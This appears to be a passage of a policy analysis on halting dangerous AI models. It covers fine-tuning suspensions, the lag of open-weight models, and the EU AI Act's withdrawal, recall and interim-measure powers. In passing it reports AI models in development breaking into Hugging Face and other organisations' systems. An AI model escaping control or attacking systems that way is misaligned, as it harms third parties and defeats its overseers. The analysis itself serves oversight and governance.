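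Suspending fine-tuning does very little if the base model itself is dangerous. All 10,000 customers could lose their fine-tuned models, and anybody with an account could still send the same dangerous request to the base model. The provider would have to withdraw the base model from its own API and from any resellers, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

After withdrawing a base model, the provider would have to check that the fine-tuned versions were gone too, because they inherit its abilities. Withdrawing the base model doesn't automatically withdraw them, as OpenAI's separate dates for babbage-002 showed. That does no harm in a planned retirement, but in an emergency it would leave the dangerous abilities available to customers who had paid to adapt the model.

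The exception is when the base model is safe to offer while its safeguards work, and dangerous only after fine-tuning has weakened them. In that case the provider should disable the fine-tuned versions, stop new fine-tuning and leave the base model available, so that most customers would notice no change.

Suspending customers' fine-tuning would not stop a model that misbehaves during the developer's own training or testing, like the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face. To stop such a model, the developer has to halt that training and testing and cut the model off from networks and tools. Closing the fine-tuning service would help only if the model had got into it, for instance to train altered copies of itself.

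### Where customers could go instead

Anyone refused by a closed service can fine-tune an open-weight model on their own or rented machines. A suspension therefore prevents less as open-weight models improve.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. It combines results from many tests into a single score for each model. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the latest date on which the leading closed model had not been clearly better.

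The estimated lag depends on what counts as catching up. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random selections of the test results. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations. If it had required the open-weight model's score to be higher outright, the lag would have been six months. Epoch AI also says it may have underestimated the gap, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones and leading companies don't always release their best models.

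*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), looks only at skills useful for hacking. It estimates that open-weight models are four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also warns that its estimate can't be used to predict how soon open-weight models will match the large jump that two closed models made in April 2026.

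Two other assessments of hacking skills are broadly consistent with this. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for such work when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. In October, Epoch AI's overview page *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months, using GLM-5.3. The tests differ, so the higher figure doesn't show that the gap widened after AISI's report.

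If open-weight models are four months behind closed ones, a customer who needs only the abilities that closed models had four months ago can start on an open-weight model today. A customer who needs the newest abilities has no substitute yet, and a thirty-day suspension will probably end before one appears. The suspension therefore works mainly against harmful uses that depend on the last few months of progress.

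It can do that only if the provider lets customers fine-tune its latest models, and OpenAI did not. The scores behind Epoch AI's May estimate show how old the models on OpenAI's self-serve platform had become.

| Model | Released | Who could fine-tune it in May 2026 | Epoch AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | OpenAI's existing fine-tuning customers | 137.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | Anyone with the hardware | 140.8 |
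| o4-mini | April 2025 | OpenAI's existing fine-tuning customers | 146.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | Anyone with the hardware | 151.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Nobody on the self-serve platform | 158.2 |

The difference between o4-mini and Kimi K2.6 is within the margin of error, but Kimi K2.6 is clearly ahead of GPT-4.1. An emergency suspension at OpenAI that month would have denied skilled customers little or no raw model ability, but it would have had more effect on customers who lacked the hardware or expertise to train a model themselves. Open-weight models that fit on a home computer are further behind closed models than the best open-weight models are. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that these smaller models matched the leading closed models within a year.

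To account for substitution in the invented example, let f be the share of harmful customers for whom an open-weight model is good enough, and m the share of those customers who switch to one. The suspension then prevents 90 × (1 − f × m) harmful models instead of 90. If f is 80 per cent and m is 50 per cent, it prevents 54, and the other 36 customers make their models elsewhere. The further open-weight models lag behind closed ones, the fewer purposes they serve and the lower f is. The inconvenience of switching lowers m, but m is likely to rise as a suspension goes on.

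For some kinds of harm, f may already be close to one. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. The model was then more than half a year behind the best closed models. Cost won't discourage many people from moving to open-weight models either. In AISI's simulated attacks, a full run cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro.

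Customers who would have produced a misaligned model by accident can also move to open-weight models and train them on the same examples. Whether the new model becomes misaligned may depend on which one they choose. Schreiber and Goldstein found that insecure code consistently affected only the largest open-weight models, but the studies that used bad advice got strong effects in much smaller ones. A customer who moves also loses whatever tests the original provider ran before deployment.

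The 36 customers who move deliberately are a bigger problem, because the provider can no longer monitor their models or disable them. The suspension might leave the public less protected against them than before. If most of the harmful customers could easily switch, the provider may do better to keep accepting jobs, test every model before deployment and disable the ones that fail.

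## The European Union's power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model

Unlike a provider suspending its own fine-tuning service, a government needs a legal power to close a company's model. The United States relied on a contested reading of its export rules to restrict Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The European Union's AI Act gives such a power to the European Commission, the EU's executive, which can request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model. A general-purpose model is one that can do a wide range of tasks and that others can build into their products, so an adapter that reproduces one person's face would probably not count.

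Under Article 2, in the Emerging Technology Observatory's copy, the Act covers companies anywhere in the world that put such a model on the EU market. Companies' duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), models already on the market when the duties began have a transitional period. That would include Gemma 3, which Google released in March 2025.

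### From questions to a fine

The Commission usually starts by asking for information. Under *Article 91* of the Act (European Commission online edition), it must explain the legal basis and purpose of its request, specify the information required, set a deadline and warn of the fines for wrong or misleading answers. The Act sets no minimum time for replying.

If the answers are insufficient, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92, after consulting a board of the member states. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk. The Act defines this as a risk that is specific to the most capable models and could cause large-scale harm, for example to public health or security. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an investigation by sending the office an alert.

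The company has to give the evaluators access. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the detailed procedure, allows the European Commission to ask for the weights, the machines that host the model and any access the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the company turn off logs that would record what the evaluators did. CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association of technology companies, objected to a draft of this rule because companies use logs to keep their models secure. The final version allows the Commission to have logs turned off only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require.

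"Where necessary and appropriate", Article 93 then lets the Commission request three kinds of measure:

- **Compliance:** the company fulfils its ordinary duties, such as documenting the model.
- **Mitigation:** the company reduces a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about one.
- **Removal from the market:** the company must "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model".

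Article 93 explicitly requires an evaluation only when the Commission requests mitigation measures. Read literally, it allows the Commission to request a withdrawal without having tested the model, although the Commission would then find it harder to show that the withdrawal was necessary. The AI Office may hold talks with the company before the Commission makes a request. If the company offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding and close the matter.

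The Commission can request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the company has to carry out the measure. The headline *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) makes this power sound more direct than it is. A company that refuses risks a fine under Article 101 of up to 3 per cent of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For companies with a turnover below €500 million, the limit is therefore €15 million.

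Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send its preliminary findings to the company and allow at least 21 days for a written response. The draft had allowed 14 days, and CCIA Europe had asked for at least four weeks. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

A large company could find it cheaper to pay a fine than to comply. If a company has a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, including €3 billion from selling one model in the EU, the highest possible fine is €600 million, or about ten weeks of that model's EU sales. The Commission could presumably fine the company again if it still refused, but each fine would need new findings and another hearing. Article 101 also mentions periodic penalty payments, which normally accumulate until a company complies, but it sets no rate for them.

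### How fast the procedure could run

The Act does set one minimum period before a withdrawal request. A provision reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* gives AI companies the procedural rights in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), a general law on product checks. Under that law, an authority must give a company at least ten working days to be heard before acting against it. If the matter is too urgent for that, the authority must hear the company as soon as possible after acting and promptly review its decision.

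The table compares the legal minimum with a rough estimate of how long each step would take.

| Step | Legal minimum | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | None | 4 to 12 weeks |
| Evaluation of the model | None | 4 to 12 weeks |
| Hearing before a measure | 10 working days, unless urgent | 2 to 4 weeks |
| Total before a withdrawal request | 2 weeks | 10 to 28 weeks |

The estimate for information requests is based on a real case. The Commission contacted OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026 about models that had broken into other organisations' systems, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that the Commission received their replies on 24 November. The press had reported the requests by 14 October, so the companies apparently took six to eight weeks to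 reply. The estimate for an evaluation is little more than a guess because no completed evaluation is publicly known.

An ordinary withdrawal would therefore probably take between two and a half and six and a half months. If the company ignored the request, a fine would take at least another three weeks, and probably much longer. The American order was much faster, coming little more than a day after Amazon's warning. But the delay would probably give European companies and their customers time to point out mistakes, such as a rule that a provider could follow only by shutting out everyone.

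### Interim measures

The Commission also has an emergency power, which took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Under Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation, it can order interim measures before it opens proceedings for a fine, including "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". The Commission needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence available before a full investigation suggests the company has broken the Act. The matter must also be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

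On paper, the Commission could issue such an order within days and hear the company afterwards. But CCIA Europe argues that the order would be unlawful. The AI Act tasks the Commission with writing detailed rules for evaluations and fines, and the association says these rules cannot create a new power to stop a model. It believes existing law allows interim measures only against AI systems, the finished products built on models.

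This is a serious objection, because Articles 91 to 93 and 101 do not mention interim measures. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it request a withdrawal and that the emergency rule only speeds this up, but this answer is incomplete because an order is stronger than a request. A court might have to decide the question, and a company might keep its model available in the meantime. The penalty for doing so is also unclear, because Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with an Article 93 request but does not mention interim orders.

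CCIA Europe also complained that the emergency rule gave companies no right to be heard. That complaint is weaker, because the general law on product checks requires a hearing after an urgent decision.

### What the Commission had done by December 2026

By early December 2026, there was no public sign that the Commission had used Article 93 or ordered an interim measure. It had sent its first formal requests for information in late August, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mondaq reports that some requests concerned safety and security, while others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

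etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported in September that the Commission had mentioned its stronger powers to restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases and was building its own secure environments for testing models. By December the Commission was considering formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic. Bloomberg's sources expected these to start that month or in January, but a Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

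If the proceedings start, they could lead to fines, but they would not take a model off the market. They might even stop the Commission from using the emergency rule, which applies "before opening proceedings". On a literal reading, the Commission would then have to use Article 93 to get a model withdrawn.

Legal experts also disagree about whether the Act covers the break-ins, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The definition of a general-purpose model in the European Commission's *Article 3* excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. But KultureGeek notes that companies with high-risk models must also assess and reduce the risks of developing them. Even if the Act applies, withdrawal would be a poor remedy for the internal prototype that took part in the attack on Hugging Face, since OpenAI was not selling it.

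### A model offered only through an API

Suppose an American company offers Alder, an invented model that poses a systemic risk, only through its API. The Commission could ask the company to restrict Alder, for instance by limiting it to approved European hospitals and security teams. It could also ask the company to withdraw Alder, which would mean no longer supplying it in the EU, or to recall it, which would mean disabling it for existing customers too. For a hosted model, withdrawal and recall have nearly the same effect, because customers can't use the model once the company stops answering their requests.

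The company could comply within hours by refusing European customers. Those customers could still reach the model through servers abroad, or through any cloud reseller whose contract doesn't require it to stop serving them too. OpenAI's ban on unsupported regions has much the same gaps.

People outside Europe could continue to use Alder. This limits the harm to lawful users, but an attacker outside Europe could still use the model against a European target.

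### A model that people have already downloaded

Suppose another company has published the weights of Birch, an equally capable model, and people have downloaded them 200,000 times. The company can remove Birch from its own page in minutes, but it cannot disable the downloaded copies the way Alder's provider could disable Alder. The legal meaning of "recall" therefore matters a great deal.

The Act defines recall only for AI systems, as any measure "aiming to achieve" their return to the provider or an end to their use. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 3* shows that the 2026 amendments did not change this definition. If the same definition applies to models, the company has to genuinely try to stop people from using Birch, but does not have to succeed. Recalls of ordinary products work similarly, since a manufacturer that recalls a toaster seldom gets every one back.

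For Birch, a genuine attempt could mean that the company publishes a warning, asks hubs to delete copies and tells other companies to stop hosting the model. If it had gated the files, it could also email everyone who had downloaded them. But it could not force many of them to delete their copies if it had released Birch under an irrevocable licence, like the one on WizardLM-2.

The definition also covers only systems supplied to "deployers", a term that in the Act excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A recall would therefore target businesses and public bodies, which are the users most likely to obey. If 10,000 of the 200,000 downloads belonged to such organisations and 80 per cent of them deleted the files, 8,000 copies, or 4 per cent of the total, would go out of use. The share of use that stopped could be much higher, since a business may serve thousands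 of customers from one copy while many private copies are unused.

CCIA Europe warned that interim measures could be "technically unworkable, especially for open-source models". That is true of retrieving copies, but it exaggerates the problem with the power as a whole, because Birch's developer can easily stop its own distribution of the model. The Commission could achieve much more before the weights were public, but the company could then argue that Birch was still a research model outside the Act.

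The open-source exemption would not protect Birch's developer. Arab48 explains that some open-source models are exempt from certain documentation duties, but that models with systemic risk are not. Like Alder's developer, Birch's would have to test the model for weaknesses and misuse, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from cyberattacks.

If Birch posed no systemic risk, the exemption would leave its developer with fewer duties to break, so the Commission would have fewer grounds for an interim measure. But the developer would still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data, and Article 93 contains no exception for open-source models. The Commission could in theory request Birch's withdrawal over a missing summary, though that would be hard to defend as necessary when it could demand the summary instead.

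### What model hubs have to do

Article 93 requests go to a model's provider. A hub that stores a copy of Birch uploaded by a third party is usually not the model's provider. It also isn't a distributor under the Act, because that definition covers only AI systems. Gorwa and Veale argued in 2023 that hubs operated in a "regulatory vacuum" between the rules for AI and those for online platforms.

The platform rules are in the Digital Services Act, a separate EU law. A host must let people report illegal content and must handle their reports carefully and without undue delay, but it doesn't have to search everything that users upload. A host that learns something is illegal and doesn't remove it promptly can lose its protection from liability. So if someone reports a copy of Birch, the hub has to work out whether a model can be illegal content.

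There are good arguments that a model can be illegal content under the Digital Services Act. The Act defines illegal content broadly, as information that breaks EU or national law either in itself or through its connection with an activity, such as selling a product. A file of weights is information in the ordinary sense. The Commission has also applied the Act to physical goods. Fakti's *EC* reports that the Commission accused the shopping site Temu of doing too little to stop sales of illegal products. If a listing for a banned toy is illegal content, a page offering a banned AI tool could be too. A model may also have memorised illegal material.

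The main argument against requiring hubs to remove models is that a model is a tool, as a defender of GPT-4chan argued. If hubs had to remove any model that could produce something illegal, they would have to remove nearly every capable model.

A withdrawal request to Birch's developer would apply only to the developer. The stranger who uploaded a copy might have broken no law, particularly if the licence allowed redistribution. A cautious hub might still remove the copy, as its own terms allow, but it would have a weaker legal reason to do so than Meta's copyright notices about LLaMA provided.

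The case for removal is much stronger for tools made to undress people in images. Since 2 December 2026, EU law has banned AI systems that generate intimate images without consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). A working image editor on Hugging Face that removes people's clothes is an AI system in the ordinary sense, but the uploader of a bare adapter could argue that it isn't one because it can't run on its own. The Commission was still collecting comments on guidelines for the ban until 8 January 2027.

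On the day the ban began, the Commission used the Digital Services Act to question Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about such apps. The Brussels Times does not list any model hub among those questioned.
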